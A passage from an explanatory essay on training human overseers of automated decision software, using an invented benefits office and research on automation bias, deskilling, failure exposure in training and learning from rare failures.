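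Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least a third of the outputs are wrong. By that standard the office would ignore four-weekly payslips. But they stress that the right cut-off depends on what is at stake, and here the office can calculate that cut-off. One in eight of these outputs is wrong, well above the 5% at which the harm averted by a closer look equals its cost. Checking all 200 would cost €4,000 and avert €10,000 of harm, so the pattern belongs in the course.

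Some of the models' errors followed teachable patterns. On one set of exam questions about health, two subjects accounted for 36.7% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors. On a set of school mathematics problems, five skills accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a stronger model, only one skill passed the cut-off, and it accounted for 11.2% of the errors. If this trend continues with newer models, trainers will have fewer patterns to teach, and each course will prevent a smaller share of the errors. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few models that are now old.

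The bigger problem was finding the patterns automatically. Stringham and colleagues tried several methods. One, which gave a language model all the wrong answers, came close to recovering the known patterns, but the region-finding method from 2023 did not. Participants in the earlier trial may therefore have learned rules that were partly wrong. A small office may do better to have an experienced caseworker read 100 errors and sort them into groups.

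The 2023 trial may also have measured the wrong thing, because someone who learns that a model is bad at algebra can correctly distrust its answer and still be unable to solve the equation. When Stringham and colleagues asked people to predict whether the model would be right, teaching had a positive effect that had not appeared in team accuracy. Such predictions are useful to an overseer who can pass a doubtful file to a specialist, but much less useful to a programmer working alone at night.

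### The order of a teaching session

Both trials used short sessions, each built around a single case. A good session for the benefits office would combine the two trials' methods and have trainees first judge the case without the software. The cleaner's claim from March shows how this could work.

The trainee first gets the claim form and the payslip, without the software's answer, and writes down "grant" or "refuse". This gives her practice at the task and shows the trainer whether she knows the law. As in the live record, having her first answer also makes her later behaviour easier to interpret. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks at cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. It counts switching to a wrong AI answer as over-reliance and refusing to switch to a right one as under-reliance.

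The trainee then sees the refusal on the same screen overseers use at work, with the income figure visible and the payslip behind a link. The screen has to be the same because the overseer in March had the right answer until she saw the refusal, and trainees can only practise resisting a confident wrong output if they feel tempted to accept it.

Next she decides whether to approve the refusal, override it, open the payslip again or ask a colleague. The trainer should let her do any of these and record which she chooses, since someone may notice that the income looks odd and still approve the refusal because she doesn't want to make a fuss.

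She gets the reference judgement and the software's reading of the pay period only after that. Overseers rarely get such feedback in ordinary work. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the right answer after every question adjusted their reliance to a language model's accuracy within a few rounds. The researchers expected less adjustment without feedback, and note that feedback outside the laboratory often comes late or not at all. In a training session, the trainee can see within seconds a verdict that took the appeals team more than two months to reach.

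Trainers can also use feedback to teach what a confidence score means. In the experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI was, judged whether its answer was right, and found out immediately. An overseer could do the same with 50 old outputs from the benefits software. She needs many results to learn how often outputs marked "96%" are wrong.

Finally, she writes a rule. The trainer first shows her two similar claims that call for different actions, such as a four-weekly payslip that the software misread and a monthly one for almost the same amount that it read correctly. The contrast is meant to show her when the lesson no longer applies. In a 2021 trial by Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 14 of the 50 participants asked to write rules wrote ones that were too broad, too narrow or about the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when it was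 good at musicians. Another 11 wrote something irrelevant. The trainer should therefore read each rule and correct it before the trainee uses it at work.

Even people who wrote correct rules often didn't follow them in the test, so a session should end with new cases, including some where the rule doesn't apply. The 2023 version also repeated each lesson a participant got wrong, which takes little effort and seems sensible. Neither trial compared different orders of the steps, so the main reason to have trainees judge first is what the trainer can learn from it.

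### Does skill fade without unaided practice?

Judging first might also protect the overseer's skill. The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), is often cited as evidence that people who work with AI lose skill, and Sánchez found no other direct evidence when reviewing the literature. The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced AI, they used it only on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

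The detection rate fell from 28.4% among 795 patients before to 22.4% among 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

However, this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, which matter more for cancer, stayed almost the same per colonoscopy. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also less than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues think lost skill explains this pattern, but a change in the patients or the pace of work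 would explain it too. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against blaming AI alone, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

The study also can't show that skill fades for lack of unaided practice, because the doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period. It would be surprising if people with an average of 27 years' experience forgot how to spot an adenoma within three months while still practising that much. Budzyń and colleagues also argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time, although they do so to rule out other causes. If AI did cause the drop, a change in attention or motivation is more plausible than a loss of knowledge, and more practice might not fix it.

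A larger study from Norway found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
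|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither the small drop among experienced doctors nor the apparent gain among inexperienced ones after AI was significant, and the gain almost vanished once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may be temporary. Their study also used a different measure and was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

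The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI, but there is no clear sign that they kept the improvement. Working beside a good system doesn't by itself seem to teach people to do what the system does. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) does report better later performance among doctors who trained with AI, but it compared only six doctors, retrospectively.

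The benefits office can find out with little extra work whether its overseers are losing skill. If overseers judge one file in twenty before seeing the system's output, as suggested earlier, the office collects 3,000 unaided judgements in six months. If second reviewers check the same files, the office can detect a drop in average accuracy of about two percentage points from one half-year to the next. Each overseer contributes only 150 judgements, which is too few to detect a drop that small in one person's accuracy.

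### Two existing practices

Radiologists have long reviewed each other's work. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, a radiologist who reads a new scan also grades a colleague's report on an earlier one. Many departments now prefer peer learning, which does not use grades. Radiologists send in missed findings and good catches, a coordinator removes the names and picks instructive cases, and colleagues discuss them at a regular conference. Ideally, the audience studies the images before hearing what the first reader missed.

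An office that oversees software could run the same kind of meeting, as long as the presenter also shows what the software produced and when the overseer saw it. People choose which cases to send in, so they can't submit a mistake that nobody noticed, and they may prefer rare and clever cases to common, boring ones. The trainer should therefore add some cases from the random re-reviews.

Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, often use calibration sessions. Several moderators judge the same posts separately, then compare their answers with the policy team's agreed verdict. They discuss any differences, and the team may rewrite an unclear rule. This works well when the main problem is that people interpret a rule differently. It is less useful for finding software faults, because moderators who all trust the same wrong label will agree with each other. In the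 benefits office, calibration could settle whether irregular tips count as income, but probably wouldn't reveal that the software misreads payslips.

### Representative sets and error-rich sets

A trainer who draws 40 files at random from the office's decisions will get a set that looks like ordinary work. If one output in 100 is wrong, there is a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) that the set contains no errors. In that case, the trainee would approve 40 correct outputs and might conclude that checking is a waste of time. Radiologists may have learned to trust a system in a similar way when its first ten suggestions were right.

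So most trainers will want more errors, and might make half of the 40 files wrong. This gives the trainee 20 chances to see what a fault looks like, but it also gives her a false idea of how common faults are. Suppose a smudged payslip is three times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones. In the training set, a file with a smudged payslip has a 75% chance of being wrong. At work, its chance is

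(3 × 1) ÷ (3 × 1 + 1 × 99) ≈ 2.9%,

which is below the 5% at which a closer look is worthwhile. The trainee has learned to notice a real clue, but if she reacts to it as she did in training, she will waste the office's money.

Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much the share of errors in a training set matters. Team A, with a d′ of 2.2, catches 60 errors a month with 300 looks and saves the office €18,000 after costs. Suppose its members train on a set in which half the decisions are wrong, and learn to treat misses and false alarms as equally likely. At the same d′, they would catch 86 errors a month but make about 1,340 false alarms. The looks would cost about €28,600 and avert about €34,600 of harm, so the saving would fall to €6,000, a third of what it was.

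People can intervene too often even without training that is full of software failures. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked experienced tutors and people without tutoring experience to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well. With AI advice, people did better than on their own but worse than the AI alone. The experienced tutors often overrode correct advice, while the others followed it more consistently and gained more from it. This shows that expertise doesn't stop people from overriding correct advice. The experiment didn't involve training on software failures, but such training could make people override correct advice more often.

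A trainer can avoid much of the problem by using the two kinds of set for different purposes. An error-rich set is good for learning what a fault looks like, but the trainer should tell trainees that errors are far rarer at work. Each faulty file should come with correct files that share its suspicious feature, in realistic proportions if possible. For four-weekly payslips, that means about seven correct outputs for every wrong one. The trainee then learns how likely a four-weekly payslip is to lead to an error, which she needs to know when one appears on her screen.

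After that, she should practise on files in roughly their normal mix, with feedback on needless interventions as well as missed errors. If she stops 15 correct files out of 100, she should learn that this cost €300 and helped nobody. Errors are rare in the normal mix, so she needs many files to see any, and it is better to spread the practice over several weeks than to fit it into a morning. Some organisations spread it out by planting cases with known answers in an overseer's live work.

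## Does meeting a system's failures in training help overseers catch later ones?

The EDPS wants training to include cases in which a system's recommendations were wrong, because "direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias". It cites one experiment for this claim, in which the machine failed to raise some alarms during training but never gave a wrong recommendation. People who had experienced these failures later followed a wrong recommendation about as often as people who hadn't.

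The EDPS's claim is still defensible because automation bias includes omission errors, which became rarer in the experiment. But the EDPS mostly uses the term for people accepting an output because a machine produced it, and the experiment showed no effect on that. Later work by the same Berlin research group supports the advice better.

### Missed alarms in a simulated spacecraft

In the experiment from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits automatically until a valve or sensor broke. An automated aid then sounded an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and listed repair steps. Participants could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last four minutes. Each reading disappeared after ten seconds,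 so the click log recorded what they looked at and when. They also had to note down a value every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, so they couldn't watch the readings all the time.

Twenty-four engineering students took part, and the researchers excluded one who ignored the instructions. In a four-hour first session, the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers told everyone that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly for half of the students but did not report two of the ten faults for the other half.

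The test took place later the same day and lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Had met missed alarms in training | Had only been warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
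| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 18% | 22% |

Students who had experienced missed alarms in training checked the readings about a third more often while the aid was silent, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault it missed. By the second missed alarm the groups were nearly equal, presumably because the other students had learned from the first. In this experiment, one failure on the job had about the same effect as the training. This result is a good argument for training when the first failure could make a family lose its home, but a weak one when it would lead to a slight underpayment.

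The groups did not differ in how they treated the aid's diagnoses, so meeting missed alarms had not made the students check diagnoses more thoroughly. On average, students opened 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end. Those who caught it had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who didn't.

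Bahner and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to the type of failure. The comparison of errors is weak evidence for this by itself. With 23 people, the researchers would probably have missed even a real difference of 30 percentage points. Also, by the fourteenth fault, all the students had met two missed alarms in the test, so the researchers were no longer comparing people with and without that experience. The data on checking avoid this second problem because they come from the first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test. The conclusion also gets some support from how many people accepted the aid's diagnosis when its alarm had just failed twice.

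### Wrong diagnoses

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same group that used the other type of failure: the aid gave some false diagnoses during training. Afterwards, people who had seen these false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned. They did not look at the readings more often while the aid was silent, although this part of the analysis was exploratory. Together, the two experiments are better evidence than either alone that the effect is specific to the type of failure, because each type changed only the matching type of checking.

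But more checking doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in a training experiment the group published in 2008. That was five of the 24 participants, too few to compare error rates between two kinds of training.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had enough participants to count errors. They taught engineering students to diagnose seven faults by hand and admitted only the 88 who passed a test. In this version, the aid carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed its diagnosis. The researchers again warned everyone to cross-check. Half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of their work with the aid. All the students then got five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a final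 wrong one.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

This is the best evidence for the EDPS's advice, since students who had met a wrong recommendation later made fewer commission errors. But if one more of those students had followed the wrong diagnosis, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The early failure also happened during the work itself, and a failure in a course may make less of an impression because trainees expect a trainer to include deliberate errors.

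Reichenbach and colleagues also asked the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses how much they trusted the aid. Trust fell sharply after an early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. But students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap showed no sign of closing over two hours. The click log is therefore a better guide to whether a lesson has lasted, because a trainer who only asked overseers how much they trusted the software might conclude that it had worn off when they were still acting on it.

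### Looking without noticing

Manzey and colleagues also tested what happens when people have never seen the aid fail. They assigned 56 engineering students to four groups of 14, three with different versions of the aid and one without it. The students with an aid had practised only with correct diagnoses, though the researchers had explicitly warned them to check. After 18 correct diagnoses in the experiment, the aid gave a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students using it followed. The fault wasn't particularly hard to find, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it correctly.

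Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. When the readings contradicted the aid, the students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each one, while those who missed it went through them at their normal pace.

Reichenbach and colleagues questioned their students straight after the final failure, and the answers help to explain this. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened them all, but four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't give a clear reason for following it anyway.

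The second experiment in the 2012 article also distinguishes between skipped checks, inattentive checks and deliberate dismissal of the evidence as causes. It closely resembles the 2010 experiment and may use the same data, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

In the benefits office, a rule such as "always open the payslip" may therefore produce overseers who open it without reading it. An exercise can guard against this by asking trainees for a detail they could only get by reading, such as the first and last day of the pay period, before they decide. It should also include some laborious checks. In the 2012 experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, but 91.1% when they also had to test the system by hand. An overseer may likewise open a payslip readily but hesitate to phone an employer.

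### Can training prevent automation bias?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This seems to flatly contradict the EDPS and the experiments described above. Since Manzey co-authored both the review and those experiments, the conflict is probably more about wording than facts.

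Instruction alone is clearly not enough to make overseers catch a system's failures. Everyone who used the aid in these experiments knew that it could fail, but 80% of those who received only this warning did not notice the first time it failed to raise an alarm. In the trial mentioned earlier, wrong advice also misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

The experiments support the review's claim about training if "prevented" means eliminated completely. Two of the 44 students with an earlier failure still followed the final wrong diagnosis, and 18% of those who had trained with missed alarms overlooked the next one. But if the review means that training makes no difference, the fall from 20.4% to 4.5% and the gap between 80% and 18% are evidence against it. Exposure to failures can reduce the bias even if no training eliminates it, but not if training has no effect.

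"Training" can also mean very different things. Parasuraman and Manzey say that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that practice with a system that always works may even encourage it. The students who had only been warned practiced for an hour with such a system, and the radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. None of this is evidence against training in which the system fails.

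The evidence best supports the weaker claim that exposure to failures reduces the bias without removing it. A course that cut commission errors from 20% to 5% would be well worth an afternoon, but the office would still need second reviews for decisions that could cause serious harm.

### What a library of failures has to contain

Researchers who study warning systems distinguish compliance, which is acting because an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is doing nothing because the system is silent. Bahner and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether the two are fully independent, but their own results suggest that people can learn to distrust a machine's advice while still trusting its silence, or the reverse. They recommend that training cover every function of the system and the ways each can fail.

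Suppose the benefits software recommends a decision on each claim and also marks claims whose documents contradict each other. A library would need cases for at least these two functions.

| Function | Failure | Overseer's likely mistake | What the exercise should practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a decision | Refuses the cleaner because it misreads her payslip | Follows the refusal (commission error) | Comparing a recommendation with the documents |
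| Marking contradictory documents | Leaves a claim with two different addresses unmarked | Doesn't look (omission error) | Checking claims that carry no mark |

Suppose the software makes 60 errors of the first kind in a month and 40 of the second, and the overseers miss half of each. A course made up entirely of wrong recommendations might cut the misses of the first kind from 30 to 10. If the training helps only with the kind of error it covers, the overseers will still miss 20 errors of the second kind, even if the office adds another hundred wrong refusals to the library.

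Appeals and alert logs contain few cases in which the system flagged nothing. A trainer who uses these records without selecting among the cases may well end up with a course that gives overseers little practice in doubting the system when it raises no alert. One way to find the missing cases is to review a random sample of unflagged claims a second time.

It is less clear how finely trainers need to divide failures into types. The experiments separate the alarm from the diagnosis, but they don't show whether someone who has met a misread payslip will also check a misread rent contract. The 2010 experiment gives some reason for optimism, because one wrong diagnosis at the start was associated with more thorough checking over the next 20 faults, and the students had to be ready for seven kinds of fault. They probably learned something like "check the diagnosis" rather than "check the nitrogen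 valve". If that holds in the office, a few varied cases for each function may be enough to make overseers check, though they will still need examples of particular faults to know what to look for.

How trainees encounter a case probably matters too. In the experiments, people operated the system themselves and the failure came without warning, while the comparison groups heard about failures in general terms. A slide show of past errors falls between the two, and these experiments don't show which it resembles more. It is safer to present each case on the normal work screen, mixed with correct outputs, and let trainees find the error themselves.

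Exposure to failures also leads to extra checking, which the researchers counted as a gain, but each closer look costs the office €20. Neither the 2008 experiment on missed alarms nor the 2010 one includes figures for how often people rejected correct diagnoses, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from telling good advice from bad and how much from greater suspicion of all advice.

### From students to working overseers

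All the participants in the Berlin experiments were engineering students, mostly in their twenties, who received €40 or €70 for a few days' work on a system they had never seen. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both complacency and automation bias also occur in experts. But experts may start from a different level. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. People who have already met many of a system's faults at work probably have less to gain from meeting them in a course. The effect may well go in the same direction for professionals, but there is no good reason to expect it to be the same size.

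The short duration is a bigger problem. An overseer who reviews 500 decisions a month gets through 20 in less than a day. The students kept up their checking over 20 correct diagnoses, which is weak evidence about an overseer who may see a hundred or several hundred correct outputs before the next wrong one. The aid also failed much more often than most real systems do, missing two of ten faults in training and getting three of 14 wrong in the test.

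In another experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control system and were tested a week later. During training, the automation worked perfectly for some people, missed faults for others and misdiagnosed faults for the rest. The resulting differences in trust disappeared during the test session. People who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when they met a wrong diagnosis. This fits the finding that what people learn is specific to the type of failure they met in training, and suggests that a course with only one type could leave overseers badly prepared for another.

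In experiments with modern AI advice, the lessons on a model's weak spots described in the last section improved people's accuracy with traffic lights but not with exam questions. Those lessons taught people where a model fails, whereas the Berlin students mainly learned that it can fail. Overseers need both kinds of knowledge, because general suspicion leads to many needless checks and a list of known faults doesn't help them catch new ones.

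In child welfare, it is also hard to decide what counts as a failure. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes interviews and workplace observations with staff who use the risk-assessment tool at the Allegheny hotline. The researchers found that staff were mainly concerned with a child's short-term safety, while the tool predicts indirect signs of risk over a much longer period. A high score can therefore be a good prediction but a poor guide to whether somebody should visit the family tonight.

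A trainer who labelled such a score a failure would teach staff that the tool was inaccurate, when the real problem is that it predicts something different from what staff have to judge. Staff would do better to learn what the score predicts, what information they get from the call that the tool lacks, and how to combine that information with the score. The success of this training for critical use is hard to measure by counting how often people agree with a score. The researchers involved workers in designing training materials, including the learning goals and the measures of success. They did not plan to fully develop or deploy materials for this tool, so the project offers ideas for a course but no evidence that one works.

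None of these experiments tested training built from an organisation's own records. The Berlin researchers scripted the failures in advance and knew which readings would expose each one. A benefits office has records of real failures, but the files are incomplete, the verdicts may be wrong, and the software may have changed since. However, its trainees would practise on the screen they use every day, with faults that have occurred, and they might remember what they learn for longer as a result.

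The office could test whether the course helps by drawing lots to decide which ten of its twenty overseers take it in January and which ten in April. In the three months between, each group would review 15,000 decisions, of which about 150 would be wrong. Somebody would have to review all 30,000 decisions again to find all of these errors. The Berlin measure of checking takes far less work, since the click log already records how often each overseer opens the payslip before she approves a refusal. To learn whether she also notices what is in the payslip, the office would need some cases with known answers.

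## How much can be learned from a record with few or no serious failures?

In the Berlin experiments, every student met a failure within a few hours because the researchers had scripted one. The overseers in the invented benefits office may wait years. One decision in 10,000 there is a serious failure, and each overseer reviews 500 decisions a month, or 6,000 a year. The chance that a year's work contains no serious failure is

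(1 − 1/10,000)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

In a typical year, then, about 11 of the twenty overseers meet no serious failures, and some of the other nine won't find out that they met one. If only a third of serious failures come to light, an overseer has an 82% chance of hearing of none among her own decisions in a given year.

### What a clean year rules out

An overseer with a clean year might conclude that the software no longer makes serious mistakes. To see how far her record supports this, let *p* be the true rate of serious failure. The chance of *n* decisions in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes, and we can look for the value at which its chance falls to 5%:

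(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent cases without a failure. For 6,000 decisions that is 1 in 2,000, five times the true rate. If the rate were higher than 1 in 2,000, a clean run of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is lower than 1 in 2,000.

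If 1 in 2,000 files led to a serious failure, reviewing every file in this office at €20 each would pay for itself by preventing those failures alone. At the true rate of 1 in 10,000, each €20 review would avert an average of €4 of harm. After a year with no serious failures, the overseer still can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

She would need 30,000 decisions without a serious failure, or five years' work, to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. The whole office makes 30,000 decisions in three months, but at the true failure rate there is only a 5% chance that none of them is a serious failure. The office's serious failures are more useful to a trainer than the rest of the pooled record. There are about twelve in its 120,000 decisions a year, enough for a short course if somebody finds them.

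A record with one serious failure provides little more information about the failure rate than a record with none. If the office finds one serious failure in 10,000 decisions, its best estimate of the rate is 1 in 10,000, but a 90% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 195,000 to 1 in 2,100.

### Where the rule of three fails

The rule assumes that someone would have recognised any failure that occurred. If people recognise only a third of failures, 6,000 decisions without a known failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 667.

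The rule also assumes that failures are independent, but serious failures often come in batches. Suppose a database fault occurs on average once in every 100,000 decisions and ruins ten claims each time. The long-run failure rate is still 1 in 10,000. If failures were independent, the office would almost never go a whole year without one. With batches, it has a 30% chance of a year with no failures, and the rule would then give an upper bound of 1 in 40,000, a quarter of the true rate. The office should apply the rule to batches instead of claims. This gives a safer upper bound of three batches in 120,000 decisions, which is 30 failures, or 1 in 4,000.

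Finally, the failure rate has to stay the same. If the developers updated the software at the end of September, only the 1,500 decisions that the overseer reviewed from October to December count as evidence about the new version, and the bound rises to 1 in 500. A change in the claims can have the same effect. If the office starts to accept self-employed claimants in spring, a winter without failures provides very little evidence about how the software handles their accounts.

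### What people infer from experience

People form an impression of risk as they work rather than calculating an upper bound, and experiments suggest that this impression gives rare events too little weight. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates this with a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about one child in 14,000. Parents who look up the figure may worry. Their doctor knows it too, but has probably vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure and may give the risk less weight.

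To test this, the researchers asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between two options with different payoffs. Half read a description of the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons. Each click drew one payoff at random, and students could click as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so every percentage below comes from 25 people.

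| Option | Alternative | Chose the option after a description | Chose the option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

Across all six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. The choice between losses is closest to an overseer's position, because a check is a small, certain loss that may prevent a large, unlikely one. Most students who had read the odds accepted the small loss, while most of those who had sampled risked the large one.

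The main reason is that the students had sampled so little. The median student clicked about 15 times per problem, roughly seven times on each button, and 78% of students saw the rare payoff less often than its probability would predict. In the problem with losses, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

An overseer who reviews 6,000 files a year learns about as much about serious failures as a student learns about a rare event from seven clicks. If 1 in 10,000 decisions is a serious failure, her files contain 0.6 failures on average, while seven clicks with a 10% chance of the rare event produce 0.7. She may learn even less than the student, since the student sees the result of every click.

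Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. So even an overseer who has seen a serious failure may give it little weight after two years of correct outputs.

Psychologists disagree about how much of this is a mistake in judgement. According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that people simply see too few rare events in small samples. Barron and Ursino argue that this is only part of the explanation. Telling overseers the failure rate for the entire office would be enough if small samples were the whole problem, but not if people also neglect rare events they know about. There is some reason to expect such neglect, because people who choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-20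 chance of losing 20 tend to prefer the certain loss at first, but switch to the gamble after a few rounds of feedback. An overseer who learns the failure rate on her first day could likewise start skipping checks after some weeks of finding nothing.

*Humans as intuitive classifiers* suggests why more experience may not fix this. It describes models in which people choose whatever worked best in the most similar past situations. An overseer may have handled 6,000 files but only a dozen that resemble the one on her screen, so she is still relying on a small sample.

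### When an overseer's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's intuition is worth trusting. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein the skills of people such as firefighters, and they expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must have had an adequate chance to learn these cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

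Some nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents, identified the signs they had used, and turned these into a training programme for new nurses. Some of the signs were not yet in the medical literature.

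In the benefits office, the dates of the pay period are an excellent cue to the payslip fault, but overseers lack practice. Each sees about 60 wrong outputs a year, so with feedback she could become good at spotting everyday errors, but she would need more than 16 years to see ten serious failures. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule among professionals. The overseer probably won't notice where her skill ends, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. If she says a file "feels fine", that may be good evidence that it contains no everyday error but nearly worthless evidence about a serious failure whose signs she has never seen.

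Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients. An overseer who approves a wrongful refusal usually hears nothing more about it, since most claimants don't appeal. If she takes this silence as confirmation, every undiscovered mistake makes her more confident.

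Kahneman and Klein think algorithms should replace loan officers' judgement, partly because so few loans default that people can't learn to recognise the bad ones. The office could likewise write a short program that holds every four-weekly payslip for a second look. Unlike an overseer, the program would be just as thorough after a thousand correct outputs, but someone would have to know about the fault already to write the program.

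### Learning from a single event

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn when they have hardly any cases to study. An organisation can learn more from an event by recording it in greater detail and asking people with different jobs and interests to interpret it. It can also study events that almost happened, or could have happened, as though they were additional cases.

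Both approaches are useful in the benefits office. A family's loss of its home counts as one case in an estimate of the failure rate, but a trainer can study the chain of events that led to it, most of which also happen on days when nobody loses a home. The chain might look like this, with invented figures.

| Step | Share of the previous step | Cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| The software misreads a four-weekly payslip and refuses the claim | – | 25 |
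| An overseer approves the refusal | 40% | 10 |
| The family is already behind with the rent | 10% | 1 |
| The correction comes too late to prevent an eviction | 25% | 0.25 |

The office would see an eviction of this kind about once every four months, but it would have ten approved misreadings every month. A reviewer who has understood one eviction therefore knows where to find many cases that began the same way. Before the office has seen a second eviction, she can also use these cases to estimate how often evictions will happen.

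The estimate is only as accurate as the percentages used to calculate it. Suppose the office measured the 25% among all families with a wrongful refusal. Families behind with the rent may be slower to appeal because they have more urgent problems, and if half of them get their correction too late, there will be an eviction every two months. A single case can't show whether the steps are linked this way.

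It can't settle an argument about causes either. A developer might blame the payslip reader, a manager the overseer, and a housing adviser the slow appeal, and each would be right that a change at that point would have saved the family's home. March and colleagues warn that the methods they describe don't guarantee valid knowledge or agreement about what an event means.

For events that have not happened yet, Kahneman and Klein recommend Klein's premortem, in which the members of a team imagine that their plan has ended in disaster and each take two minutes to write down why. In the benefits office, overseers could imagine that a family has lost its home, list the steps that might have led to it, and search the log for the early ones. If they find that letters sometimes go to old addresses, they have discovered a danger before anybody has lost a home because of it. If the log contains none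 of the steps, the story is still only imagined, and a trainer shouldn't present it as fact.

### Near misses

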